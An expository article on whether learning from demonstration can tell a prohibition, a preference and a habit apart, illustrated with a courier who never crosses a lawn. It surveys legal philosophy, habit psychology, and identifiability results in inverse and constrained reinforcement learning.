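# Telling prohibition, preference and habit apart in human demonstrations

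## What separates a prohibition, a preference and a habit?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns to do a task from a record of a person doing it. The record, called a demonstration, may capture a driver's steering, a surgeon's hand movements or a pedestrian's route. People use the method because much of what matters in a task is hard to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the gap that drivers keep when they merge on a highway, which depends on speed, traffic and weather in a way no simple formula captures.

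A demonstration shows what a person did, but the machine has to infer why the person didn't do something else. Somebody may forbid the other action, the person may dislike it, or the person may always have acted this way and no longer think about it. A machine that infers the wrong reason does as well as one that infers the right one until circumstances change and the three reasons call for different behaviour.

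### A courier and a lawn

Suppose a courier delivers parcels to an office building behind a lawn. On all thirty recorded trips, she takes the path around the edge, although walking straight across would save her a minute. A delivery robot will soon take over her deliveries and can learn from these recordings. Should it ever cross the grass?

If the owner of the lawn does not allow people on it, the courier is respecting a prohibition, which is a rule that a person or group holds against an action, whatever the actor wants. If she avoids the lawn because she hates wet shoes, she is acting on a preference, which is how much she wants or dislikes an action or its result, and other gains can outweigh it. If the lawn was a building site when she started the job, and she has walked around it ever since, she is following a habit, which is a pattern set by past repetition that persists even when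 another action would now serve her better.

*STERLING* (2023), a paper on how ground robots learn to recognise terrain, describes a test in which a human operator ranked sidewalk, grass and bush. The operator ranked sidewalk above grass in one run and equal to it in another, and the robot reached its goal in both while following the ranking. Its planner treated the ranking as a set of penalties, which is right for a preference. But a robot that plans this way would cross the grass if every other route carried a high enough penalty, and that would be a violation if the operator had ranked grass lower because it was prohibited.

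The table sets out what each explanation predicts when one thing changes and the rest stays as it was.

| What changes | The owner forbids crossing | The courier dislikes walking on grass | The courier follows a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut saves more time | She still walks round | She crosses once the saving outweighs the dislike | She walks round at first; a large gain may make her stop and think |
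| Nobody is watching | She walks round if she accepts the rule, and may cross if she only feared a reprimand | She walks round | She walks round |
| A different courier takes over | The new courier also walks round, once he knows the rule | The new courier follows his own taste | The new courier has no such routine and probably crosses |
| Roadworks close the usual path | She looks for another way round, or turns back | She crosses if the remaining detour costs her more than wet shoes | She may walk up to the barrier before she chooses afresh, and may then cross |
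| The owner gives permission | She crosses | She walks round | She walks round at first |

Someone acting on a preference tends to change their behaviour when time is short, but not when given permission. A strict prohibition tends to hold even under time pressure and to give way only to permission, while a strong habit tends to persist in both cases, at least for a while. These tendencies depend on assumptions that could fail. For example, most people dislike wet shoes, so a second courier who also walks round the lawn is little evidence of a prohibition. Permission to cross also changes nothing if it comes from someone with no authority over the lawn.

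### Where the distinctions come from

The distinction between habit and rule owes most to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he compared a group whose members go to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads in church. Both groups behave regularly, but members of the second criticise anyone who departs from the pattern and regard the departure as a good reason for the criticism. At least some of them also see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group, whereas people who share a habit need not know that they share it.

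Hart called this last feature the internal aspect of rules, and illustrated it with chess. An observer who didn't know the players' attitudes could record that they all move the queen in the same way. The record would leave out their view that everyone ought to move it that way, which they express when they correct each other, make demands and admit their own mistakes. Hart added that a feeling of compulsion is neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting a rule. Like that observer's record, the courier's thirty recordings contain the regularity but not the attitude.

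A person can accept a rule without approving of it. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), an essay on Hart, describes acceptance as a disposition to follow a rule and judge conduct by it, which may come from self-interest, tradition or the wish to fit in. The essay distinguishes this from the attitude of the "bad man" of legal theory, who conforms only to escape punishment. The two behave alike when observed but may behave differently when unobserved, which is why the table splits that row. A courier crossing the lawn at night therefore does not prove that there is no rule against it.

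Hart's theory also explains how one owner's instruction can bind a courier. A group may accept a rule that a certain person's instructions, within some domain, count as standards of behavior. If people generally accept that owners decide who walks on their land, an owner can prohibit walking on the lawn by putting up a sign, and can lift the prohibition by giving permission.

A group's rules need finer sorting, and the usual terms come from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of *Norms in the Wild*, she asks whether people's choices depend on what they expect of others. If every courier in the district walks round the lawn, for example, the question is whether each does so because of what they expect of the other couriers.

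- The pattern is a custom if each of them does it because it suits them, as people open umbrellas in the rain whatever their neighbours do.
- It is a descriptive norm if each prefers to walk round on condition that the others do. Bicchieri's examples include fashions and traffic signals.
- It is a social norm if each prefers to walk round on condition that most of the others do and that most of the others think one ought to.

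Bicchieri notes that a custom and a descriptive norm may look identical to an observer, and suggests asking people what they would do if most of those around them behaved differently to tell the two apart. Prohibitions are also difficult to identify by observation because, as she mentions only in a footnote, an observer does not typically see the behaviour a norm forbids.

Bicchieri's figures on female genital cutting show how far conduct and preferences can diverge. In surveys from Burkina Faso in 2006, the prevalence of the practice among women aged 15 to 49 was 72.5 percent, while support for it was 11.1 percent. An observer who inferred preferences from frequency would have greatly overestimated support. Bicchieri could not tell from the surveys why the gap existed, because they covered women's attitudes but not their beliefs about what other people expected of them.

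Bicchieri uses "preference" roughly as economists do, for a disposition to choose one thing over another, all things considered. In that sense, someone who loves chocolate but is allergic to it prefers vanilla, and a courier who obeys a ban prefers the path. This definition doesn't distinguish following a rule from having a preference. To keep that distinction, one has to use the word only for the courier's own wants and dislikes, and count the rule separately.

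Psychologists define habit by its mechanism. *Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016) describes a habit as a learned response that is triggered by recurring cues in the surroundings and changes little when the person's goals or the action's results change in the short term. In one experiment the paper reviews, cinema-goers with a strong popcorn habit ate a lot of popcorn even when it was stale and they disliked it. Such behaviour is common enough to matter for anyone who learns from recordings. When people noted once an hour what they were doing, about 43 percent of the actions were ones they performed almost daily and usually in the same place.

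*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) opens with an example similar to the closed path in the table. A professor heads for the usual entrance to his office building although he knows that renovation work has closed it. He notices his mistake at the barrier and goes to another door. The paper describes habits as a default that people can override when they have the motive and the opportunity. The third column of the table therefore shows what the courier does first, not necessarily what the courier will do on the tenth trip.

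Two recent papers test whether AI agents can apply Hart's distinction between what people regularly do and what they are required to do. In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer agent joins a community that enforces one norm, such as adding a smiley face to messages, by excluding those who break it. Individual members also have quirks that nobody enforces, such as writing in lowercase, and the newcomer should learn only the norm. *NormGym* (2026) took eight norms that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and added a meaningless regularity, never enforced by sanctions, to the behaviour of all the other agents. The model did as well as before on most of the norms, but worse on the two that put a door off limits. In one of these, it mistook the other agents' pauses for a rule about queueing and right of way, and missed the ban on the door. Eight norms are a small sample, but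 the failures were on prohibitions, where the key evidence is an action that no agent takes.

### Where the categories mix

A courier may start walking round the grass because of a sign and come to dislike treading on it. Bicchieri describes this as internalisation, in which people form moral beliefs that match the group's standard. Those beliefs are then enough to motivate them, and they often feel guilty when they lapse. Ordinary people seem to expect internalisation. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 Americans about strangers who might leave a tray in a restaurant or drop litter in the street. The participants' estimates of what a stranger wanted shifted with whether they thought a norm existed. A courier who has internalised the rule may keep walking round after the owner gives permission to cross, and so look like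 someone with a simple dislike of walking on grass.

A custom can become a norm and later revert to a custom, as Bicchieri says happened with the white wedding dress. Obeying a law can also become a habit. Hart's example is that Englishmen drive on the left out of habit, in contrast to paying taxes, which people may do regularly but never effortlessly. The English driver is following both a rule and a habit, and the question of which one explains his driving may have no answer until one of them changes.

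The courier's own account doesn't settle the question either. Wood and Rünger report that people tend to infer from how often they do something that they meant to do it, so a courier who takes a path out of routine might sincerely say that she likes it. The boundary between habits and other behaviours is also blurred. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)*, a study of individual differences in habitual behaviour, found many everyday behaviours in the middle of its scale, with no obvious threshold between habits and the rest.

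Two deeper theoretical objections would each merge a pair of columns in the table. Some psychologists hold that goals drive all human action, and that the professor at the closed door still had a goal of using the old entrance. If so, a habit is a kind of preference. Wood and colleagues answer that nobody could refute this view, because its defenders can always posit another goal after the fact. That seems right as far as it goes, and the warning applies to machine learning too, where a modeller can always add a reward for taking the usual path. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) raises the other objection, that preferences do not precede social life and that people construct them from memories, identity and the present social context. This may well explain where the courier's dislike of the lawn came from. It leaves the table mostly intact, because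 the rows concern how she would respond now to a longer detour or to the owner's permission, and a dislike with social origins can still give way to a large enough gain.

An action may also be missing for two ordinary reasons that belong in none of the three columns. The courier may be unable to cross, perhaps because her trolley sinks into the turf, or she may never have thought of crossing. Habit makes the second reason more likely. In a study of travel choices that Wood and Rünger describe, people with strong habits of cycling or driving looked at fewer alternatives. Both reasons can coexist with a ban. Hart observed that some laws prohibit things many people would never think of doing, and asked what it means to say that such people obey. The robot may have wheels that grip and a planner that considers every route, so neither reason would stop it from crossing, but any ban would still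 apply.

### The formal vocabulary

To learn from the recordings, a machine needs a model of the task and a model of the person. The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of states (where the courier is and whether she still has the parcel), actions (a step in some direction), the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and rewards. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state to express how good it is for the agent in the model. The reward might be minus one for every second that passes, with more subtracted for every step on wet grass. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

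Real people do not always take the best action, and most methods therefore assume a noisily rational demonstrator, also known as a Boltzmann-rational one. The probability of an option rises exponentially with its reward:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of the option)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and the larger β is, the closer the person comes to always picking the better option. Suppose the courier has two routes, and crossing is worth two units less to her than walking round. She crosses on about 12 percent of trips when β is 1 and on about one trip in 400 when β is 3, and the chance never reaches zero however large β gets.

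Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the formula by imagining a person who settles for a result somewhat short of the best. Fixing the size of the shortfall and assuming nothing else about the person gives the formula, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists further justifications but points to rivals, including random-utility models, in which people maximise a value that itself fluctuates. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the formula describes a failure to optimise and does not model learning, a limit that matters more for habits. With β and rewards fixed, the courier's first trip and her thousandth follow the same probabilities.

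Inverse reinforcement learning uses the model in reverse, working from observed behaviour to a reward function that would make that behaviour likely. The idea goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work on control theory in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into AI in 2000. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) found that setting β too high, which assumes the person is more consistent than she is, is especially harmful to the learner's estimate. It also found that fitting β to the person lets the formula approximate many systematic biases. For the courier, the basic method returns a penalty for grass. It represents her avoidance as a preference because it infers only a reward function.

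The formal counterpart of a prohibition is a constraint, which limits what a policy may do in pursuit of reward. Liu and colleagues describe a version in which certain actions carry a cost, tracked separately from reward, and the policy must keep the expected total cost at or below a limit. If each step on the grass costs one unit, a limit of zero makes the constraint hard, and the courier never walks on the grass. The constraint is soft if the limit is above zero, and she may then sometimes cut a corner as long as her average total cost stays within the limit.

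Constraint inference, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning, infers such limits from behaviour. Most of its methods assume the reward function is known, because otherwise many combinations of rewards and constraints would fit the same demonstrations. Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an agent whose goal is to take the shortest route across a grid. The learner plans the shortest route, finds that the expert never enters some region on it, marks that region as off limits, and plans again until its route matches the expert's. Given the courier's recordings and a reward for speed alone, this procedure would mark the lawn as off limits to the robot, whether the courier avoided it because of a ban, wet shoes or an old building site.

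The basic model has no such counterpart for habit. A policy depends on the present state, so what the courier did last month makes no difference unless the modeller includes it in the state or adds a separate component for it. Some psychologists add a component. Wood and colleagues, for example, describe a model in which one module selects actions by the value of their outcomes and another selects whatever the person has done most often. A learner that has only rewards and constraints must represent the courier's routine as a dislike of grass or a ban on it.

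## Can one person's behaviour in one setting show which it is?

One person's behaviour in one setting usually cannot show whether it comes from a prohibition, a preference or a habit, even if the learner has unlimited recordings. A rule that limits an action and a dislike of the right strength lead to the same choices in the same proportions, and a habit can match both. A learner can in theory identify a total ban, but may need thousands of recordings to do so.

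### Reward functions that behaviour cannot separate

Part of the difficulty would exist even without rules, because many reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, and a learner that sees only the behaviour cannot choose between them. The simplest example is adding a constant to the reward. If the courier gained ten extra units of reward for every second of her shift, whatever she did, she would have no reason to do anything differently. A learner can therefore infer from her recordings which actions she prefers, but not whether she likes the job.

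A less obvious case is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 1, every spot on the grass has a potential of −5, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. The courier then loses five units of reward when she steps onto the grass and regains them when she steps off. Every route that starts and ends off the grass has the same total reward as before, so her choices don't change. A learner could therefore return this reward function, with its large penalty for stepping onto grass, for a courier who doesn't mind grass.

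Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains when the demonstrator is noisily rational and the learner knows her policy exactly. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. So a task with 100 states and four actions has 400 unknown rewards, and the behaviour leaves 100 numbers free. These free numbers are the values of the states, meaning how well the agent can expect to do from each state onward. The learner can pick any values v it likes, and exactly one reward function will then fit both those values and the observed policy π:

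r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Behaviour in one setting does not show whether a person values an action for itself or for what it leads to. The courier may take the path because she enjoys it or because she likes where it brings her.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) reached a matching result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They acknowledge that it requires infinite data and a demonstrator who follows the assumed noise model. Human demonstrators seldom do. They also showed that a perfect optimiser reveals less than a noisy one, because her behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous states and actions, such as a robot's position and speed. Demonstrations still cannot determine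 the reward for any action the demonstrator has no chance of taking, which includes missing actions.

The distinction matters only when the job or the setting changes. A robot that does the same job in the same place can use any reward function that exactly fits a noisy demonstrator, because all of them give the same best policy there. Robert Lucas made a similar point about economics in 1976, when he argued that people's decision rules change when economic policy changes, so a model fitted to their old decisions will mislead.

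### How a limit turns into a penalty

Rules add another ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under two conditions an agent with a rule behaves exactly like an agent with no rule and a suitably lower reward for the restricted actions. The proof uses the Lagrange multiplier, a standard optimisation tool for replacing a limit with a penalty.

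Let μ(s, a) be the share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The agent's average reward is then the sum of r(s, a) × μ(s, a) over all states and actions, or r·μ for short. The rule is the constraint c·μ ≤ b, where c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s and b is a limit. Let H(μ) measure how evenly the agent spreads its choices within each state. An agent that maximises r·μ + H(μ)/β follows a version of the noisily rational formula in which an action's reward includes what the action leads to.

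The agent with the rule maximises r·μ + H(μ)/β among the policies that keep c·μ at or below b.

1. Remove the rule and charge the agent a price of ξ units of reward for each unit of cost, with a fixed refund of ξ × b. The agent now maximises r·μ + H(μ)/β + ξ(b − c·μ) and may go over the limit if it is willing to pay.
2. Any policy that respects the limit has b − c·μ of zero or more, so it scores at least as well with the price as it did with the rule. The best score at any price is therefore at least as high as the best score under the rule.
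3. Find the price ξ\* that makes the best score as low as possible. Under the two conditions, that score comes down to exactly the best score under the rule.
4. Take the policy that was best under the rule. At the price ξ\* it scores at least what it scored before, and no policy can score more than that. So it is also a best policy for the agent that pays the price.
5. The refund ξ\* × b is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice. Without it, the agent maximises (r − ξ\*c)·μ + H(μ)/β, which is what an agent with no rule and the reward r − ξ\*c would maximise.
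6. The noise term H leaves only one best policy, so the two agents follow the same one.

Since the policies are identical, every sequence of states and actions has the same probability under both, so more recordings of the same kind would provide no evidence for one explanation over the other.

The first condition is that the noise term makes the best policy unique. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what happens without this condition. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 1, and a rule caps the better one at 75 percent of choices. A perfect optimiser under the rule takes it exactly 75 percent of the time. The matching penalty on the better action is 1, which makes both actions worth 0. An agent that faces this penalty instead of the rule is indifferent between all mixtures, so it might settle on 75 percent but has no reason to. If a perfect optimiser kept steadily to such a mixture, that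 would therefore be some evidence of a rule, but few human demonstrators are perfect optimisers.

The other condition is that the rule must allow a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. A total ban fails this condition, so it needs separate treatment.

A limit does not change a person's behaviour if she would stay within it anyway. A courier who wants to cross on 60 percent of trips and is allowed to cross on up to 75 percent behaves as she would without the rule, so recordings of her trips contain no evidence of it.

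### Three couriers who cross on three trips in four

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate the ambiguity with a single state and two actions. With only one state, potential shaping just adds a constant to the reward, so any other ambiguity comes from the rule.

In the courier's terms, suppose that walking round the lawn is worth 0 to her and crossing is worth 2, because it saves time. The owner allows crossing on at most three quarters of trips, so that the grass can recover, and β is 1. If there were no limit, she would cross with probability

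e² / (e⁰ + e²) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88

which is more than the owner allows. To find what she does instead, consider her gain from crossing slightly more often when she already crosses with probability p. It is 2 − ln(p / (1 − p)), where the logarithm comes from the noise term. At p = 0.75 the gain is 2 − ln 3, or about 0.90. It is still positive, so she would like to cross more, and she stops at 75 percent only because of the limit. The leftover 0.90 is the price ξ\*.

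Another courier faces no limit. Crossing saves her the same time, worth 2 units, but it gets her shoes wet, which she dislikes by 0.90 units. The net value of crossing is about 1.10 units, or ln 3, so she crosses with probability 3 / (1 + 3), which is also 75 percent.

A courier's habit can produce the same figure without any limit or any difference in reward. Suppose she has crossed on three quarters of her trips for years and continues in the same proportions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not discuss habit, but their framework can represent it. They allow a noise term that pulls the policy towards a reference policy, as a way to include prior knowledge about the demonstrator. If the reference is the courier's own past behaviour, the probability of an action becomes proportional to its past share times exp(β × reward). When the rewards are equal, each action's probability equals its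 past share.

| | What holds crossing at 75 percent | Share of trips with a crossing now | Share if the owner sets no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier under a limit | Crossing is worth 2, and the owner allows it on three quarters of trips | 75 percent | 88 percent |
| Courier who dislikes wet shoes | Crossing is worth 2, less 0.90 for the shoes | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| Courier with a routine | Neither way is worth more, and she repeats past proportions | 75 percent | 75 percent |

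The last column shows that the explanations differ in substance, even though no recording made under the present arrangement can reveal the difference. Lifting the limit also doesn't show whether the behaviour comes from dislike or routine.

The three can also mix. With β at 1, the formula for the courier with a routine extends to all of them:

ln(odds of crossing) = ln(past odds) + (reward difference) − (price of the limit)

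The recordings supply the left side of the equation, ln 3, but the right side has three unknowns. A courier who used to cross on nine trips in ten, and has since come to prefer the path by ln 3 (about 1.10 units), also crosses 75 percent of the time, because ln 9 − ln 3 = ln 3. This simple model treats a habit as a pull of fixed strength. If a learner also has to allow for people who plan badly, even more combinations of wants and mistakes fit the recordings.

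The limit also hides how much the courier wants to cross. She would cross on 75 percent of trips whether crossing were worth 5 or 50 units to her, and an observer who ignored the limit would estimate her preference at 1.10 in every case. That estimate predicts her current behaviour perfectly, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a learned reward function carries over to all nearby settings and all limits only if it matches the true one up to a constant.

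### Constraint inference as a form of reward inference

If a limit and a penalty produce the same behaviour, an algorithm that infers limits may do the same thing as one that infers penalties. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows when this is true.

Earlier methods for constraint inference run three searches, one inside another:

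max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of [ J(expert, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ]

J is a policy's expected total reward. The innermost search finds the policy π that beats the expert by the widest margin under the penalty λc. The outer searches find the cost c and the multiplier λ that minimise this margin, so that the expert's behaviour looks like the best available.

The first half of their Theorem 4.1 removes the search over λ, because the cost c and the multiplier λ appear only as the product λc. If the set of candidate costs contains every positive multiple of each of its members, any product λc is also a candidate, so searching over c alone finds the same optimum. The second half also requires the set of policies to be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and rewards and costs to be weighted sums of the same fixed features. Under these conditions, the order of the remaining searches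 makes no difference, and any solution to a suitable inverse reinforcement learning problem also solves the constraint problem. Throughout, the learner knows the task reward r and infers only what must be subtracted from it.

Hugessen and colleagues then tested whether the simpler search also works in practice, where neural networks represent the costs and the conditions hold only loosely. They used five simulated robots from the benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022). Most of the hidden constraints forbid the robot from entering part of its track. They measured the reward that the robot collected before its first violation and the share of episodes with a violation.

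With five training runs per task, the plain version of the simpler method broke the constraints less often than the established three-search method, and the difference was significant on three of four summary statistics. It also tended to collect more reward, though not always significantly. A version with three technical improvements collected significantly more reward on all four statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three. Hugessen and colleagues also trained on demonstrations for one robot, of which 20, 50 or 80 percent contained violations. Both methods kept violations near zero, and the simpler one collected significantly more reward only at 20 percent.

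The results varied widely between runs, and the two methods trained the policy with different algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues do not claim that theirs is always better. But the experiments do support the narrower claim that matters here, that treating the rule as a penalty did no worse in the setting where the robot learned it.

Learning a penalty as part of the reward may take less data than inferring a separate constraint. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived bounds on how many samples each approach needs. The bound for inferring a separate constraint is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Yue and colleagues do not recommend learning a penalty for every purpose, since new rewards in another setting can outweigh it.

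The theorem also shows that having "constraint" in an algorithm's name doesn't establish that the algorithm has learned a prohibition. The algorithm finds a quantity to subtract from the known reward, and the engineer decides whether to call it a constraint. Hugessen and colleagues say that a user can take the penalty their method learns and impose it as a constraint on a new task, with a new multiplier. This makes sense if the penalty came from a safety rule, but if it came from a courier's dislike of wet shoes, it would turn a preference into a ban.

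Knowing the task reward narrows the possibilities but does not solve this problem. If the learner knows that the time saved is worth 2 units, it can work out that something holds the courier back by 0.90 units. To conclude that this is a rule, it would also have to know that the 2 units already include everything she dislikes about crossing, which is what it was trying to find out. Even then, it might not know which rule. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that different sets of constraints may explain the same demonstrations. Methods therefore look for the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely, using greedy approximations because an exact search is intractable.

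A stronger assumption about what people can want sometimes makes it possible to tell a prohibition from a preference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran an experiment on a grid of 36 cells, with two rules that each limited the expert to spending at most 2 percent of its time in a particular block of cells. They gave the learners the expert's exact behaviour, so lack of data could not explain any errors. One learner knew the rules and assumed that only the 20 cells on the edge of the grid could carry a reward. It reproduced the expert's behaviour almost perfectly. A learner that made the same assumption about rewards but ignored the rules was off by about 0.1, on a scale where 2 is the largest possible error. It could not penalise the restricted cells away from the edge, so it could not reproduce the effect of the rules.

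When Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour let the learner without rules place rewards on any cell, its error fell to about a tenth of its earlier level. In theory it should have fallen to zero, because penalties on the restricted cells can then replace the rules. The remaining error probably comes from the optimisation. A recording can therefore reveal a rule to someone who already knows that the person has no feelings about what the rule restricts, but nobody could assume that about wet grass.

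### What a total ban adds

If the owner forbids crossing altogether and the courier always obeys, the probability of a crossing is zero. If a noisily rational courier merely dislikes crossing, the probability stays above zero, however strong her dislike. A learner that assumed this model could therefore tell the two cases apart with unlimited recordings.

To see how much this helps with a realistic amount of data, suppose again that crossing saves time worth 2 units and β is 1, and that the owner tightens the limit step by step. A limit of p has the same effect as a dislike of 2 − ln(p / (1 − p)). A 95 percent chance of at least one crossing requires ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) trips, rounded up.

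| Share of trips on which the owner allows crossing | Dislike with the same effect, in units of reward | Trips for a 95 percent chance of at least one crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 0.90 | 3 |
| 10 percent | 4.20 | 29 |
| 1 percent | 6.60 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 8.91 | 2,995 |
| None | No finite dislike | She never crosses |

Below 10 percent, each tenfold cut in the limit adds only about 2.3 units to the matching dislike but requires ten times as many trips. At one delivery per working day, a courier would need about twelve years to make 2,995 trips. A learner that watched her for all that time without seeing a crossing could be fairly confident that she crosses less than once in a thousand trips, but it still could not tell a ban from a dislike of 12 units.

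The original courier made thirty recorded trips and never crossed. Suppose, as in the earlier example of noisy choice, that crossing is worth two units less to her than walking round. A ban that she always obeys guarantees thirty trips without a crossing. If β is 3, the dislike alone produces the same record about 93 percent of the time, so the record favours the ban by a factor of only 1.08. If β is 1, the dislike produces it only about 2 percent of the time, and the record favours the ban by about 45 to 1. The record can therefore be strong evidence against a mild dislike in an erratic person. But a learner rarely knows how strong the dislike is or how erratic the person is, and a stronger dislike or a steadier person would fit the record almost as well as a ban.

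The contrast between zero and almost zero also depends on the exponential formula. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the noise term is a sum of squared probabilities instead. With that noise, a person who prefers one of two actions by 2 units never takes the other, and a short calculation shows that a gap of 1 unit is enough. A perfect optimiser never takes the worse of two actions, however small the difference. An ordinary dislike can make people like these avoid an action as completely as a ban would, so even unlimited data would not tell the two apart.

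A single crossing would not prove that there is no ban, either. People sometimes break rules they accept, out of haste or inattention, and a model that gives a forbidden action zero probability cannot account for such lapses. If the model allows for them, a prohibition also predicts an occasional crossing, and a dislike of the right strength can again predict the same behaviour.

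## When is an action's absence evidence that it is forbidden?

An action's absence is evidence of a ban only to the extent that the person would have taken the action without one. For example, we wouldn't infer a rule from a courier never entering a building through a second-floor window, because the courier would use the door anyway. Constraint inference calculates how strong this evidence is. It can give enormous odds in favour of a ban, but those odds are only as reliable as the learner's knowledge of what the person wants.

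### Ten trips past the lawn

Suppose the learner has ten recordings of the courier, who takes the path every time. Let p be the probability that she would cross the lawn on any one trip if nobody had banned it. A ban that she always obeys makes ten trips without a crossing certain. Without a ban, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)^10, provided that each trip is a separate choice. The ban therefore explains the record better by a factor of

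1 / (1 − p)^10

After ten trips, the factor is 5^10, or about 9.8 million, if p is 0.8, but only about 1.7 if p is 0.05. With the lower p, the learner would need about 314 trips to reach 9.8 million.

To calculate the probability of a ban, the learner also has to know how common bans are. If one lawn in a hundred has a ban, the first record raises the probability from 1 percent to about 99.999 percent, while the second raises it from 1 percent to 1.7 percent.

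The figure of 0.8 is an assumption about what the courier wants. In the noisily rational model with β at 1, it means crossing is worth about 1.39 units more to her than walking round. The assumption is wrong if she hates wet shoes or settled into her route long ago. The table compares the ban with several alternatives, using made-up but plausible figures for the last two.

| Explanation without a ban | Chance of crossing on each trip | Chance of ten trips without a crossing | Factor in favour of a ban |
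|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing holds her back, and crossing saves useful time | 80 percent | 1 in 9.8 million | 9.8 million |
| Nothing holds her back, but crossing is seldom useful | 5 percent | 60 percent | 1.7 |
| She has a settled habit of taking the path | 1 percent | 90 percent | 1.1 |
| She strongly dislikes wet shoes | 0.1 percent | 99 percent | 1.01 |

The factor of 9.8 million is therefore strong evidence that something keeps the courier off the grass, but hardly any evidence that the reason is a ban.

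Habit also makes it wrong to multiply the factors from each trip together. Suppose the courier chose her route freely on her first day, with a 20 percent chance of picking the path, and has repeated that choice ever since. Her ten trips then reflect only one decision, so the factor in favour of a ban is 5 no matter how many more trips she makes.

### Searching for the missing actions

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) introduced the standard algorithm. The learner starts with a baseline model of the task that includes a reward function but not the unknown constraints. It then looks for the constraints that would make the demonstrations most probable.

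1. The baseline model assigns each possible trip ξ a probability of exp(R(ξ)) / Z, where R(ξ) is the trip's total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trips. This is the noisily rational formula for whole trips, with β folded into the reward.
2. Adding a ban C gives every trip that breaks it a probability of zero. The sum over the remaining trips, Z(C), is smaller than Z, so each remaining trip becomes more probable.
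3. The probability of N independent demonstrations is the product of their exp(R) terms divided by Z(C)^N. If even one demonstration breaks the ban, the probability is zero.
4. The rewards of the demonstrations are the same whichever ban the learner tries. The best ban is therefore the one that removes the most probability from the baseline model without excluding any demonstration. If it removes a share p, the demonstrations become 1 / (1 − p)^N times more probable, which is the courier's formula again.
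5. The learner adds this ban to the model, recalculates the probabilities and looks for the next one. It stops when the next ban would improve the match by too little.

Each candidate is a ban on a single state, action or feature, such as "on grass". Choosing bans one at a time may not find the best set, but Scobee and Sastry prove that two bans chosen this way remove at least 75 percent of the probability that the best pair would remove. For larger sets, the guarantee never falls below about 63 percent.

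To see the search at work, suppose the courier has four possible routes and all ten recordings show the path.

| Route | Baseline model | After a ban on the lawn | After a further ban on the car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | 80 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Round the path | 15 percent | 75 percent | 94 percent |
| Through the car park | 4 percent | 20 percent | 0 |
| Through the loading bay | 1 percent | 5 percent | 6 percent |

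The ban on the lawn comes first and makes the recordings 9.8 million times more probable. A ban on the car park makes them another 9.3 times more probable. A ban on the loading bay would make them a further 1.9 times more probable, even though the courier had little reason to go there.

This example also shows why the search needs a limit. Banning something that no demonstration contains never makes the demonstrations less probable, and usually makes them more probable. As Scobee and Sastry point out, a learner free to choose any set of bans will therefore always choose the most restrictive one, which forbids every action in every state where the demonstrations don't include it. A robot under those bans could only repeat moves it had seen. They suggest restricting the search to a library of plausible bans, penalising large sets, or adding bans one by one with a stopping rule, which is the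 option they chose.

Their rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted trips differ from the recorded ones. The search stops when the next ban would reduce this divergence by no more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1 for their main results. They preferred this rule to one based on the probability of the demonstrations, because that probability depends on the number of demonstrations.

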